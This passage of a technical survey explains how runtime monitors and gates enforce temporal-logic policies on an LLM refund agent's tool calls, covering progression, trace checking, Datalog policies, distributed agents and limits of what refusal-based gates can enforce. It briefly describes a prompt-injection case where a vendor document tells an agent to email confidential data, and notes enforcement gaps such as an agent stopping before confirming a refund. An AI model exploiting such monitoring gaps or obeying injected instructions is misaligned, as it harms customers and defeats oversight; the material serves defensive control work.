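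Simple rewriting reports a violation only when the formula simplifies to `false`, which can happen later than the first bad prefix. In the booking example, the formula after the cancellation includes `F ticket` and `G ¬ticket`. No trace can satisfy both, but a monitor that only applies rules such as "false and anything is false" doesn't detect this. A later message from the customer leaves both parts unchanged. The formula becomes false only when the customer gets a ticket or the session ends without one. By then, the gate has already allowed the cancellation that made a violation unavoidable.

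Winkler and colleagues solve this problem with satisfiability checks. After each action, their monitor does the following:

1. Rewrite the formula as if the action were the last. The result is true or false.
2. Rewrite the formula as if the session continued, which gives the formula for the rest of the trace.
3. If step 1 gave "false", check whether any trace satisfies the new formula. If one does, the verdict is "currently violated", and otherwise it is "permanently violated".
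4. If step 1 gave "true", check whether any trace satisfies the negation of the new formula. If one does, the verdict is "currently satisfied", and otherwise it is "permanently satisfied".

For a safety property, the monitor can skip the check in step 3, because "false" in step 1 already means a permanent violation.

One rewriting step takes time linear in the length of the formula but can double that length. Two refunds in a row, for example, produce `F confirm ∧ F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm)`. If the monitor doesn't remove such duplicates, the formula can grow exponentially with the number of actions. With suitable simplification, only finitely many different formulas can occur, though possibly doubly exponentially many. The same formulas eventually recur, so the monitor can store and reuse the results of its satisfiability checks.

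Winkler and colleagues compared the two approaches using DECLARE constraints they had extracted from records of real business processes. For each process, they monitored the conjunction of its constraints on 100 random traces from its records. Each method had 180 seconds per trace, including any compilation.

| Method | Traces completed, of 3,637 | Median time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton (fastest compiler) | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
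| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

The automaton was faster when the compiler finished building it, but the compiler often didn't finish. The parallel method starts with progression and switches to the automaton if the compiler finishes. Across these traces and a second set of more artificial formulas, progression completed 18 percent more cases than the automaton, and the parallel method about 30 percent more.

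This comparison somewhat understates how fast automata would be for a company that deploys an agent. The experiment included compilation time for every trace, and compilation took more than 90 percent of the automaton method's time. A company can compile its rules once and use the same automaton in every session.

Progression is more useful when the rules change during a session. A compiled monitor needs a new automaton for each new formula, while a progression monitor can add the new formula to the one it is already rewriting. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) describes this flexibility as an advantage of rewriting, though rewriting requires more work at each event. Progression can also report a separate verdict for each rule in a long conjunction, which helps explain a refusal.

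Winkler and colleagues also extend progression to formulas that compare numbers. One example requires a value *x* to increase at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If the first two values are 0 and 3, the rule is permanently violated, since *x* has passed 2 and isn't allowed to decrease. An automaton that treats the comparisons as unrelated predicates would report only a current violation. No algorithm can determine the verdict for all such formulas, so a monitor may run forever on some of them. Of 36 test problems, progression completed 32 within the time limit and the automaton method completed 19.

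### Checking the stored trace directly

A third approach keeps the original formula and the whole trace, and evaluates the formula again after each action. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) proves when this is enough to find every bad prefix. For a safety property, the monitor reports a violation if the trace so far proves that the formula is false, and otherwise reports that the outcome is still open. For a cosafety property, where every satisfying trace has a prefix after which no continuation can violate the formula, the monitor reports satisfaction in the same way.

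The method works if every bad prefix contains enough information to show that the formula is false. Brunello and colleagues, following earlier work, call a formula that meets this condition "intentionally safe". Some badly written formulas don't meet it. For example, `G(a ∨ (X b ∧ X ¬b))` requires every action to be *a* unless the next action both is and isn't *b*. The exception is impossible, so the formula means `G a`, and any action other than *a* is already a violation. But the direct check also evaluates the exception, which it can't do before the next action.

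The known method for deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is intentionally safe can take exponential memory. On finite traces, every formula of the form G ψ, where ψ contains only past-time operators, is intentionally safe, so no check is necessary. Every safety property that LTLf can express has an equivalent formula of this form. The corresponding result for cosafety properties covers formulas of the form F ψ. On infinite traces, some formulas of each form fail the condition, but an algorithm can identify them using polynomial memory.

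The past-time versions of obligations 1 and 2, `G(read → O verify)` and `G(external → ¬O confidential)`, have the required form, and so does the version of obligation 5 that restricts `end`. The response version, `G(refund → F confirm)`, is neither a safety nor a cosafety property, so these results don't cover it.

Each evaluation takes time proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula. With a formula of ten symbols, the check after the hundredth action of a session takes on the order of 1,000 elementary steps, and the checks after all hundred actions take about 50,000 in total. A computer does this in well under a second, so re-evaluating the formula after every action is unlikely to matter for an agent that makes a few hundred tool calls. Brunello and colleagues give proofs but no measurements in this paper. They mention that trace checking gave a substantial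 speed-up in a separate study, which combined monitoring with machine learning to predict failures.

### Past-time formulas as stored bits

A monitor for a past-time formula doesn't need to keep the whole trace either. The value of each past-time operator depends only on the current action and on values from the previous one:

- Y φ is true if φ was true at the previous action.
- O φ is true if φ is true now or O φ was true at the previous action.
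- φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous action.

The monitor can therefore store one bit for each value it will need at the next action. Three bits are enough for obligations 1, 2 and 5.

| Obligation | Subformula | New value of its bit | The gate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `O verify` | `verify` now, or old bit true | `read` if the bit is false |
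| 2 | `O confidential` | `confidential` now, or old bit true | `external` if the bit is true |
| 5 | `¬confirm S refund` | `refund` now, or old bit true and no `confirm` now | `end` if the bit is true |

For each proposed action, the gate computes the new bits and tests the rules. If it refuses the action, it keeps the old bits. The bit for obligation 5 records the same information as the states "owing" and "clear".

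This also explains why past-time formulas have smaller automata. A monitor that stores *k* bits has at most 2^*k* states, and each action determines the next state uniquely. Because the past is fixed, the monitor has no alternatives to track and doesn't need the second exponential step. Brunello and colleagues state the general result that a past-time formula has a deterministic automaton whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length, compared with doubly exponential for LTLf.

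The saving is greatest when the rule uses past-time operators from the start, because translating it from LTLf can lengthen the formula enough to cancel the benefit.

### Time and memory per action

In the table, *n* is the length of the formula and *t* is the number of actions so far. The automaton sizes are worst-case.

| Method | Work before the session | Work per action | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
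| Automaton | up to doubly exponential in *n* | one transition | the automaton and its current state |
| Progression with satisfiability checks | almost none | two rewritings and at most one check, which can take exponential time or more | the current formula, which can double at each action without simplification |
| Trace checking | none | about *n* × *t* steps | the formula and the whole trace |
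| Past-time bits | almost none | about *n* steps | at most about *n* bits |

The worst cases matter little for the refund assistant because the LTLf formulas for its individual rules have small automata. They matter more when a company needs one monitor for dozens of rules that can conflict. The monitor can then start immediately by using progression while the compiler tries to build the automaton in the background.

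## Combining order, data and totals in one policy

The shop's most important refund rule combines obligations 4 and 7. The agent may refund an order only after a supervisor has approved that order, and no customer may receive more than $500 in a day. None of the three notations expresses this rule well by itself. A finite automaton can't store approvals for an unknown number of orders, a budget doesn't record whether an approval came first, and LTLf has no order numbers or sums.

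A developer can keep the data outside the formula and give the formula only yes-or-no answers about it, or use a richer logic with variables, clock times and arithmetic. The first option is simpler to run, but the second puts more of the rule in the formula.

### Counters outside the formula

In the simpler design, the gate stores a set of approved orders and a total for each customer and date. It gives the formula two predicates about the pending refund. The predicate `approved` is true if the refund's order is in the set, and `fits` is true if the customer's total plus the amount is at most $500. The rule is `G(refund → (approved ∧ fits))`.

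In the following session, orders 17 and 18 both belong to Ana, who has received nothing today.

| Proposed action | `approved` | Total + amount | `fits` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `approve(17)` | | | | allow |
| `refund(18, $40)` | false | $40 | true | refuse |
| `refund(17, $300)` | true | $300 | true | allow |
| `approve(18)` | | | | allow |
| `refund(18, $250)` | true | $550 | false | refuse |
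| `refund(18, $200)` | true | $500 | true | allow |

Xiao and colleagues write their contracts for agents this way. Their session state holds the history of events, a set of named facts such as the caller's identity, and a list of counters. A numeric predicate compares a constant with the number of calls to a tool, the value of an argument or the tokens used so far. Because each predicate depends only on the current action and the stored state, the formula is still ordinary LTLf and compiles to a finite automaton whose size stays the same as the stored data grows.

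The formula for the refund rule needs no memory of its own, so its automaton has a single live state. Other rules use both kinds of memory. Suppose a refund that takes a customer's daily total above $300 must come directly after a new verification. With a predicate `above300`, the rule is `G((refund ∧ above300) → Y verify)`. Its automaton has two live states, which record whether the last action was a verification. The dollar amounts don't affect the number of states.

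This design has two drawbacks. The first is that the formula doesn't define `fits`. Ordinary code decides whether refused refunds count and which time zone sets the date, and someone who reviews only the formula won't find a mistake in that code.

The other drawback is that the monitor doesn't represent how the predicates relate to the numbers. Suppose the shop adds an action `promise`, which promises the customer a goodwill payment of at least $50, and a rule that the payment must follow before the session ends. Ana has already received $460 today when the agent proposes `promise`. Only $40 remains under the cap, so the agent can't keep the promise today. An LTLf monitor for both rules doesn't detect this, because the formulas allow a later $50 payment for which `fits` is true. It reports only a current violation, so the gate allows the promise.

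### Variables for orders and customers

First-order temporal logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Obligation 7 becomes `∀x G(refund(x) → O approve(x))`, which covers every order, including those placed after the shop wrote the rule.

Elkoussy and Perez use a fragment of this logic in AgentLTL. Their quantifiers range over values that occur in the trace, such as file names or tool arguments, and the software replaces each quantified formula with one copy per value. On the trace `approve(17), refund(17), refund(18)`, the copy for order 17 is true and the copy for order 18 is false, so the trace violates the rule. When this check runs before each call, the pending call can add a new value and so a new copy. Nested quantifiers multiply the copies, so a rule about pairs of orders needs 400 copies in a session with 20 orders.

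Quantifiers can also relate several values to each other. Suppose a refund needs approvals from two different supervisors:

`∀x G(refund(x) → ∃s ∃t (s ≠ t ∧ O approve(x, s) ∧ O approve(x, t)))`

Giving each order its own finite-state monitor isn't enough here if the list of supervisors can change. The monitor would have to record who gave the first approval, and a fixed number of states can't represent every possible supervisor.

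A monitor can store tables instead of copying formulas. A past-time formula without variables needs only one bit per temporal operator. With variables, the bit for `O approve(x)` becomes a table of all approved orders, and the gate looks up the pending refund's order in it. In an IBM research report, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues describe a monitor that works this way and discards data once no current or future check can need it. If all the tables are finite, a relational database can hold them. A negated condition can require an infinite table, because infinitely many possible order numbers have no approval. The formula for obligation 7 avoids this problem because the gate only needs to check the order named in the refund.

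The rule determines how much the monitor can discard. Under obligation 7, an approval stays valid for ever, so the table never shrinks. If a refund used up its approval, the monitor could then delete the row. The survey *Runtime verification* calls first-order monitoring drastically harder than the propositional kind. Its solution represents the data with binary decision diagrams, graphs that store large Boolean functions compactly.

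### Clock times and sums inside the formula

Metric first-order temporal logic attaches time intervals to the temporal operators. For example, the rule that a refund needs an approval less than 24 hours old becomes `∀x G(refund(x) → O[0,24h) approve(x))`, where the interval limits how far back the "once" operator `O` applies. The monitor can then delete each approval after a day.

The interval alone doesn't add up money. In *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015), the logic also has aggregation operators modelled on those of SQL, the standard database query language. SQL can group the rows of a table by customer and sum the amounts in each group, and a formula can now do the same with past events. Let *n* be a refund's number, *x* its order, *c* the customer, *a* the amount and *d* the date. In simplified notation, the shop's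 rule has two parts:

- `G ∀n,x,c,a,d (refund(n,x,c,a,d) → O approve(x))`
- `G ∀c,d (SUM of a over all n,x,a with O refund(n,x,c,a,d) is at most 500)`

To check a pending refund, the gate evaluates both parts as if the refund had already run. The formula now contains the whole rule, including the definition of the daily total.

The refund number *n* keeps the sum from missing repeated refunds. A table in this logic is a set of rows, so without *n*, two $40 refunds to Ana for the same order on the same date would be identical rows and count only once.

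Obligation 4 sets a limit per calendar day, so the formula groups refunds by date. A limit for any 24-hour period would use an interval instead. Obligation 6 combines an interval with a count. An interval requires the monitor to keep each event until it leaves the window, as a sliding log does. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes software that processes timestamped tables step by step for formulas of this kind.

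The logic also has future operators with a time limit, which can express rules such as "a confirmation follows within five minutes". A monitor may have to wait until the limit has passed before it can decide whether such a rule holds. A gate must allow or block an action before it runs, so rules that use only past operators suit it better. In their IBM report, Basin and colleagues leave open whether the logic can express more with past and time-limited future operators than with past operators alone.

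### Arithmetic across steps

Tables and sums don't solve the problem with the promise, because adding up past refunds doesn't show which later payments are still possible. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) defines a logic that can express this problem exactly. It is LTLf with linear constraints on numbers, where a constraint can refer to a variable's next value, written with a prime. Winkler and colleagues used the same logic for the numerical tests described in the previous section.

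Let `total` be what Ana had received before the current action, and let `amount` be what the current action pays her. The rules are:

- `G(amount ≥ 0 ∧ total' = total + amount)`
- `G(total + amount ≤ 500)`
- `G(promise → F(amount ≥ 50))`

Under the first formula, payments are never negative and the total carries over to the next action. If `promise` occurs when `total` is 460, the third formula requires a later payment of at least $50. That would bring the total to at least $510, which the second formula forbids. The correct verdict is therefore "permanently violated", and a gate that receives this verdict refuses the promise.

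Felli and colleagues' main example is about auctions in which a seller's accomplice bids to drive up the price. One warning sign is a bid that raises the price by at least 20 percent when nobody else has bid for a while. The formula for a user *u* is `F(b' = u ∧ t ≤ ε ∧ p' ≥ 1.2 p)`, where *p* is the price, *b* is the last bidder, *t* is the time left in the round and ε is a small constant. The formula compares each price *p* with the next price *p'*, which a total or a count can't do.

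No algorithm can compute the correct verdict for every formula in this logic. For any formula φ, a trace with one action violates X φ because it has no second position. The violation is current if some continuation satisfies φ, and permanent if none does. A monitor that always gave the correct verdict would therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable. Felli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide satisfiability once constraints refer to next values.

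Monitoring is possible for all formulas that compare only values at the same position. It is also possible for formulas with finite summary, which roughly means that finitely many different constraints are enough to describe how past values restrict later ones. The formula for Ana's total refers to a next value, so the first result doesn't cover it.

The logic also has a fixed list of variables, so it can track Ana's total but not a separate total for every customer. Metric first-order logic can do that but, as Felli and colleagues point out, its monitors look ahead only a limited distance. Neither logic alone lets a shop both track any number of customers and get early warning of impossible promises.

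### Whether a rule can ever fire

A team that writes many rules will want to check before deployment that each one can fire, meaning that some trace violates it. A rule that counts calls to `send_mail` never fires if the tool is called `send_email`, and the shop might not notice for months. Ray shows that the difficulty of this check depends on what the policy may do with its counters.

Ray's automata have registers and a counter for each key, and may also have a fixed number of global counters. For a daily cap, the date is part of the key, so the counters never need a reset.

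If a policy has two global counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero, no algorithm can decide in general whether it ever fires. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are very simple computers. Such a machine has a list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. Each instruction does one of three things:

- Add 1 to a counter and go to a given instruction.
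- Go to one instruction if a counter is zero, and otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to another.
- Halt.

No algorithm can decide whether a given one of these machines ever halts. Ray turns each machine into a policy whose state is the current instruction. Each `tick` action carries out one instruction, and reaching "halt" is a violation. The `safe` action leads to a state that permits everything from then on, so the policy always allows some traces. The policy can fire if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether a given policy can fire could therefore also decide whether a given machine halts, so no such algorithm exists.

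A shop could easily end up with such counters. The number of open files and the number of unconfirmed refunds both go up and down, and a rule about `end` tests whether they are zero. If a policy language lets authors combine two such counters freely, no check works for every policy written in it, though this doesn't make a particular rule about files hard to analyse.

Ray also describes a restricted class for which the check is possible. For each restriction, the table gives one rule that meets it and one that doesn't.

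| Restriction | Meets it | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Counters only grow | total refunded today | number of files open now |
| Guards compare counters with constants | total at most $500 | files opened equal files closed |
| Each key is independent | a cap for each customer | Ana may not receive more than Ben |
| Components don't read each other | an approval per order and a cap per customer | a senior approval of an order raises the customer's cap |

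The second restriction is necessary because two counters that only grow can simulate one that can also shrink. For example, the number of open files is the number opened minus the number closed, so it is zero when those two counts are equal.

The shop's refund rule appears to fit this class as two components. One is keyed by order and records whether the order has an approval. The other is keyed by customer and date and holds the total. A trace violates the policy if it violates either component, and neither component needs to read the other's data.

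For policies in this class, the check is in PSPACE, like the satisfiability check for LTLf. The argument has three steps:

1. Treat all totals above the largest relevant constant as equal. With a cap of $500 in whole dollars, the analysis distinguishes the totals from 0 to 500 and "more than 500", which makes 502 values. The total never goes down, so amounts beyond the cap make no difference.
2. Consider only one customer. If some trace exceeds Ana's cap, removing all actions for other customers leaves a trace that still exceeds it. It doesn't matter how many customers the shop has.
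3. Pick one component and search for a violation, step by step. The number of possible situations can be exponential in the length of the policy, since a number with 16 binary digits can be as large as 65,535. The search stores only the current situation and a step count, so its memory stays polynomial.

Enforcing a policy is much easier than analysing it. Even for the policy built from a two-counter machine, the gate only carries out one instruction per action and blocks the `tick` that would reach "halt", without having to determine whether the machine would eventually halt. For the shop's rule, the gate looks up one order and one total, compares two numbers and updates the total. If the totals are in a balanced search tree with a million keys, finding one takes about 20 comparisons. Memory grows with the number of keys.

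Enforcement is this easy only if the policy explicitly marks which states are violations. For the promise, the monitor must instead determine whether any continuation could still comply. This requires considering all possible futures, much like checking whether a rule can ever fire.

Ray's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. The argument with two-counter machines is a standard technique that Ray takes from earlier work, so it is unlikely to be wrong. The PSPACE result for the restricted class is Ray's own and deserves more caution. Ray gives a written proof and also ran a program that compares the simplified analysis with the full one for caps up to three and traces of up to five actions. Ray presents this program as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

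### Datalog rules over the history

A policy can also treat the history as a database and derive each decision from it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that does this with policies written in the database language Datalog. A Datalog policy is a set of rules that derive new facts from known ones. In a rule, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

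The authors' blog post, *Securing AI agents* (sasylabs), starts from a rule that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, and mentions approvals from anywhere up a reporting chain. For the refund assistant, such a policy could look like this, with `Before(e, r)` for "event *e* is in the history of refund *r*":

```
Above(s, p)  :- Manages(s, p).
Above(s, p)  :- Manages(s, q), Above(q, p).
Approved(r)  :- Refund(r, x, p), Before(e, r),
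                Approval(e, x, s), Above(s, p).
Deny(r)      :- Refund(r, x, p), not Approved(r).
```

The first two rules define who is above whom. The second is recursive, so it covers chains of any length. The third finds an approval of the same order *x* by someone above the employee *p* for whom the agent acts, and the last refuses the refund if no such approval exists. Without recursion, a policy needs a separate condition for each chain length.

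Recursion also helps track information as it spreads. In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains an instruction to send out internal data, and the agent reads a confidential file and tries to email someone outside the company. The policy marks the document as untrusted and the file as sensitive. Each mark passes to every event that depends on a marked one, and the policy refuses any external email that carries both marks.

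FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. A message from the model depends on every message in its prompt, and a tool's result depends on the call. When the agent proposes an action, the gate waits until the graph contains everything that led to the action. The gate then adds facts about the action and the user's identity, and evaluates the policy. A derived `Deny` blocks the action even if another rule derives `Allow`. If the policy derives neither, a default applies.

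An unnecessary dependency in the graph can make the gate refuse actions it should allow, while a missing one can let a violation through. For a single agent whose prompt contains the whole conversation, every action depends on everything before it, so the graph gives much the same information as an ordered trace. The graph is more useful when several agents work in separate contexts, because an email from an agent that never received the confidential data doesn't carry the mark, even if another agent read the file earlier.

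For a fixed policy, Datalog evaluation always terminates, and its running time is polynomial in the number of facts. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time of less than a millisecond on simulated customer-service tasks. Memory use grows with the graph, which gains nodes with every message, call and result. Analysing a policy before deployment is also harder here. The software can check for contradictory or redundant rules but may miss problems in policies with recursion.

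The version of Datalog that Palumbo and colleagues describe has recursion and negation, but the $500 cap also needs a sum. FORGE lets a policy call outside functions, and one could look up the customer's total. That would put the cap back in ordinary code, as in the design with external counters.

Xiao and colleagues object that FORGE's language has no temporal operators, so a policy can require an earlier action but not a later one. The shop can avoid most of this problem for obligation 5 by using the version that restricts `end`, which depends only on the past.

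### Agents without a common log

When several agents run at the same time, an agent may make a decision without knowing about an event that has already happened. *Causal Past Logic* is a notation for such decisions. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, added it to ZipperGen, a framework that derives a program for each agent from a programmer's description of how the agents work together.

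In Bollig's example, one agent tests a code change, a second checks its security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the change passed both the tests and the security check, and the Committer has seen no later failure of either. Both results must be for the version it is about to merge.

Rules in this logic use the past-time operators "yesterday" and "since" for each agent's own history. They can also refer to another agent:

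- `@TestRunner.candidate` is the version that the testing agent was working on at its latest event known to the Committer.
- `@TestRunner(φ)` means that φ was true at that same event.

Leaving out some bookkeeping between versions, the condition on the tests is:

`@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)`

An event counts as known if it happened on the Committer's own side or if a chain of messages has carried information about it to the Committer. Suppose the Committer receives a message that the tests passed. A later test fails, but the message about the failure is still on its way when the Committer decides. The condition is true, so the Committer merges the change. A monitor that read all events from one log, in the order the agents sent them, would block the merge.

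The decision follows from what the Committer could know, but the company may want a different one. If a merge is hard to undo and a central log is available, checking the log is safer. *Causal Past Logic* suits systems without such a log, or cases where waiting for one would take too long. The same applies to a refund agent that acts on a supervisor's approval while the message withdrawing it is still in transit.

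The monitor needs no central store. For every other agent, each agent records the number of that agent's events it knows about, the latest known truth value of each part of each rule, and the latest known values of variables such as `candidate`. It attaches this information to every message. For each agent, the receiver compares event counts and copies the sender's information only if the sender's count is higher, so older messages that arrive out of order can't overwrite newer information. The receiver then adds its own new event to its count and evaluates the rules.

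Bollig proved that this procedure always computes the correct truth values, and checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In the merge example, each event takes at most about 0.07 milliseconds, and each message carries 1.2 kilobytes of extra data. The extra data grows with the number of agents, from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 with 32 in a test with a fixed rule size.

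It is easy to write a rule that checks the wrong agent's history. Bollig had a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra write two small workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results, but in one run the model first placed "since" outside the `@` operator, so the rule tested the deciding agent's history instead of that of the agent that had reported the results. The model's own tests exposed the error, and it corrected the rule.

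Refund agents can check approvals locally, but enforcing the $500 cap requires a shared total with reservations. If each agent checks the cap against only the events it knows about, two agents that haven't yet received each other's events can overspend, just as two sessions can when they read the same old balance.

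## What a gate can enforce by refusing actions

A gate that can only refuse actions can't produce an action that the agent never proposes, so it can't enforce some policies, regardless of what notation the monitor uses or how much memory the gate has.

### Why refusing enforces only safety properties

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a violation. Such a monitor, as mentioned earlier, can enforce only safety properties. The argument has four steps:

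1. The monitor watches a single run. Its decision can't depend on what the program would have done in other runs, so the policy has to be a test on individual traces.
2. The monitor doesn't know the future. If the trace so far fails the test, the program might stop right there, so the monitor has to prevent that trace even if a continuation would have repaired it. It therefore enforces the policy exactly only if every continuation of a failing trace also fails.
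3. The monitor has to intervene after finitely many steps, so every violating run must have a finite prefix that already fails.
4. By step 3, a violating run has a failing prefix, and by step 2, no continuation of that prefix complies. This makes it a bad prefix, so the policy is a safety property.

The response version of obligation 5 fails at step 2, because a later `confirm` can repair a trace that ends with a refund. Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

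The shop's gate refuses a call and lets the session continue, whereas Schneider's monitor halts the program. Schneider notes that this milder response doesn't make any more policies enforceable. The table sorts the eight obligations and splits obligation 5 into its two versions.

| Obligation | Safety property? | What the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | `read_order` before any `verify` |
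| 2 | yes | an external email after a confidential reading |
| 3 | yes | the fourth `refund` |
| 4 | yes | a refund that would take the customer's daily total above $500 |
| 5, as "a confirmation follows every refund" | no | no refusal is enough |
| 5, as "no `end` while a refund is unconfirmed" | yes | `end` |
| 6 | yes | the eleventh email within 60 minutes |
| 7 | yes | a refund of an order without an approval |
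| 8 | yes | anything except `checkpoint` at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on |

Even a safety property doesn't make the agent do anything. An agent that stops after nine actions complies with obligation 8 without ever saving a checkpoint. The enforcement gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* has the same limit. It prevents the agent from repeating a finished step without authorisation, but not from omitting a step that is due.

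Schneider's theorem is about enforcing a policy exactly. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces every weaker one, so a gate that refuses all refunds satisfies obligation 5. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker) excludes such solutions by requiring a monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through complies with the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already comply.

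### Edit automata and buffered payments

Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor with more options can enforce more than safety properties. Their edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts or insert one on the program's behalf. It can therefore delay an action by suppressing it, letting the program continue as if the action had run, and inserting it later.

Take the rule that a confirmation follows every payment. The automaton holds each refund, and everything after it, until the agent confirms.

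| The agent attempts | The automaton releases | Still on hold |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(17, $40)` | nothing | the refund |
| `send_email` to a colleague | nothing | the refund and the email |
| `confirm` | the refund, the email and the confirmation | nothing |
| `refund(18, $30)` | nothing | the second refund |
| nothing, because the connection drops | nothing | the second refund |

The automaton never issues the second refund, so every payment made is confirmed. If the agent confirms all its refunds, the same actions happen in the same order, but later.

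The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so a compliant run keeps returning to a point where nothing is outstanding. Every safety property is a renewal property, but the stricter reading of obligation 5, which requires a separate confirmation for each refund, is not. An agent could eventually confirm every refund but always make the next one before confirming the previous one. At least one confirmation would then always be outstanding, so the automaton would hold every payment forever.

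This can't happen if every session ends. Edit automata can then enforce any rule that software can check on a complete trace, as long as a session with no actions complies with the rule. In theory, buffering therefore solves the problem of obligation 5.

An agent usually needs the result of one call before it makes the next. Suppose the confirmation has to include the payment's reference number. The agent waits for the number before it calls `confirm`, and the automaton waits for `confirm` before it pays, so neither can continue. The automaton could return a made-up result, such as "paid". The agent would then tell Ana that her money is on its way, but the payment service might reject the payment because her card has expired. In that case, the trace would contain a refund attempt and a false confirmation.

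*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) proposes a model of monitors, called mandatory results automata, in which the program waits for the result of each action before it attempts another. The paper illustrates the need for this model with a program that reads an input and prints it. The program can't print before it has the input, so a monitor can't delay the read until the program tries to print.

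Mandatory results automata are weaker than edit automata, because they can't postpone a decision until they have seen later actions. They are stronger than monitors that only halt the program, because they can insert actions and change results. For example, one can ask the user to confirm a shutdown before passing the command on, and another can remove hidden files from a directory listing. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that mandatory results automata can enforce all safety policies and also some policies that require something to happen. The shop could protect confidential orders by having the gate remove the confidential fields from the result of `read_order`, so that the agent would have nothing confidential to put in an email.

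Ligatti and colleagues list other actions that don't suit buffering. A monitor can't report an email as sent, wait for the reply and then cancel it. An action that depends on the time may have a different effect if it runs later. Buffering works better when the gate controls the effect, as with database changes that it can commit together. It would also work with a payment service that prepares a refund, returns a real reference number and pays only after a second call.

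### The limit for irreversible tool calls

Ray considers gates that can't buffer calls, because every call they allow takes effect immediately and irreversibly. Ray also requires a strict form of transparency, in which the gate must allow each proposal unchanged when the agent makes it, as long as the agent's proposals comply. Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy permits at least one trace, the policy is a safety property, and the gate's memory can recognise the good prefixes, which are the partial traces without a bad prefix.

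One half of the proof is the gate described earlier, which refuses any action that leads to the sink. The other half shows that no gate can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property:

1. If a policy isn't a safety property, some violating trace has no bad prefix. Every beginning of this trace is also the beginning of a compliant trace.
2. Suppose an agent proposes the violating trace one action at a time. At each step, the gate has seen only what it would have seen in a compliant session, so transparency forces it to allow the action.
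3. The gate therefore allows the whole violating trace, which means that it isn't sound.

A trace that ends with a refund violates obligation 5. The gate has to allow the refund because a confirmation may follow, but if the agent then stops, the money has already been paid out. Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't solve this, and neither does replacing the refund with another action. If the replacement isn't an equivalent payment, the gate changes a session that would have complied, and if it is, the agent can still stop before sending the confirmation.

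The condition on memory follows from treating the gate as a recogniser that accepts a sequence of actions if it refuses none of them. The accepted sequences are exactly the good prefixes, so a gate with finitely many states can enforce only policies that a finite automaton can recognise. Such a gate cannot enforce obligation 7 for an unlimited number of orders, even though that obligation is a safety property.

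The theorem assumes that all predicates are correct. It doesn't cover delays, retries, or how a refusal changes what the agent does next. A gate that refuses every action from some point on still counts as sound, so soundness doesn't guarantee that the customer's request gets done.

### Events that a gate can only observe

Some safety properties are unenforceable because the gate can't prevent the event that violates them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Every violation has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit.

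Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this distinction into the theory. They separate controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from events that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their examples are both safety properties:

- After a failure, there must be no login for at least three time units.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units.

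A monitor can enforce the first rule by preventing logins until enough ticks have passed. It can't enforce the second, because the violation happens at a tick, which the monitor can't prevent. The trace can still comply right after the request, and there is no action between then and the violation that the monitor should have prevented.

The general condition is that every violating trace has a bad prefix ending with an event the monitor can prevent. Checking this condition is PSPACE-complete when a finite automaton describes the policy and undecidable when a context-free grammar does.

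Obligations 4 and 6 depend on the clock but meet the condition, because the passage of time only relaxes them. A rule requiring the agent to confirm each refund within five minutes doesn't meet the condition, since the agent can violate it by waiting.

Tool results can cause the same problem. Suppose the shop let the agent read only one confidential order per session, and only the result of `read_order` showed whether an order was confidential. After the agent read one confidential order, the gate would have to refuse all further reads, including those of ordinary orders, or risk a violation. To enforce the rule exactly, the gate would have to look up each order's status before the call. Obligation 2 avoids this problem because only the later email can violate it.

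*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends the two categories to a lattice of levels of control. In the shop example, the gate can block a refund, might be able to add a checkpoint itself, and can only observe the clock.

### Three ways to handle obligation 5

To get refunds confirmed, the shop can change the rule into a safety property or let the gate do more than refuse actions. The three methods below require different things from the agent.

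A rule can set a deadline counted in actions, such as requiring the agent to confirm a refund within its next three actions. If the first two actions after the refund aren't confirmations, the gate refuses everything except `confirm`. It also has to refuse `end` until the agent confirms, or the agent could close the session before the deadline. This method assumes the agent keeps acting. If the agent stops right after the refund, it never reaches the deadline, so it hasn't broken the rule, even though Ana gets no confirmation.

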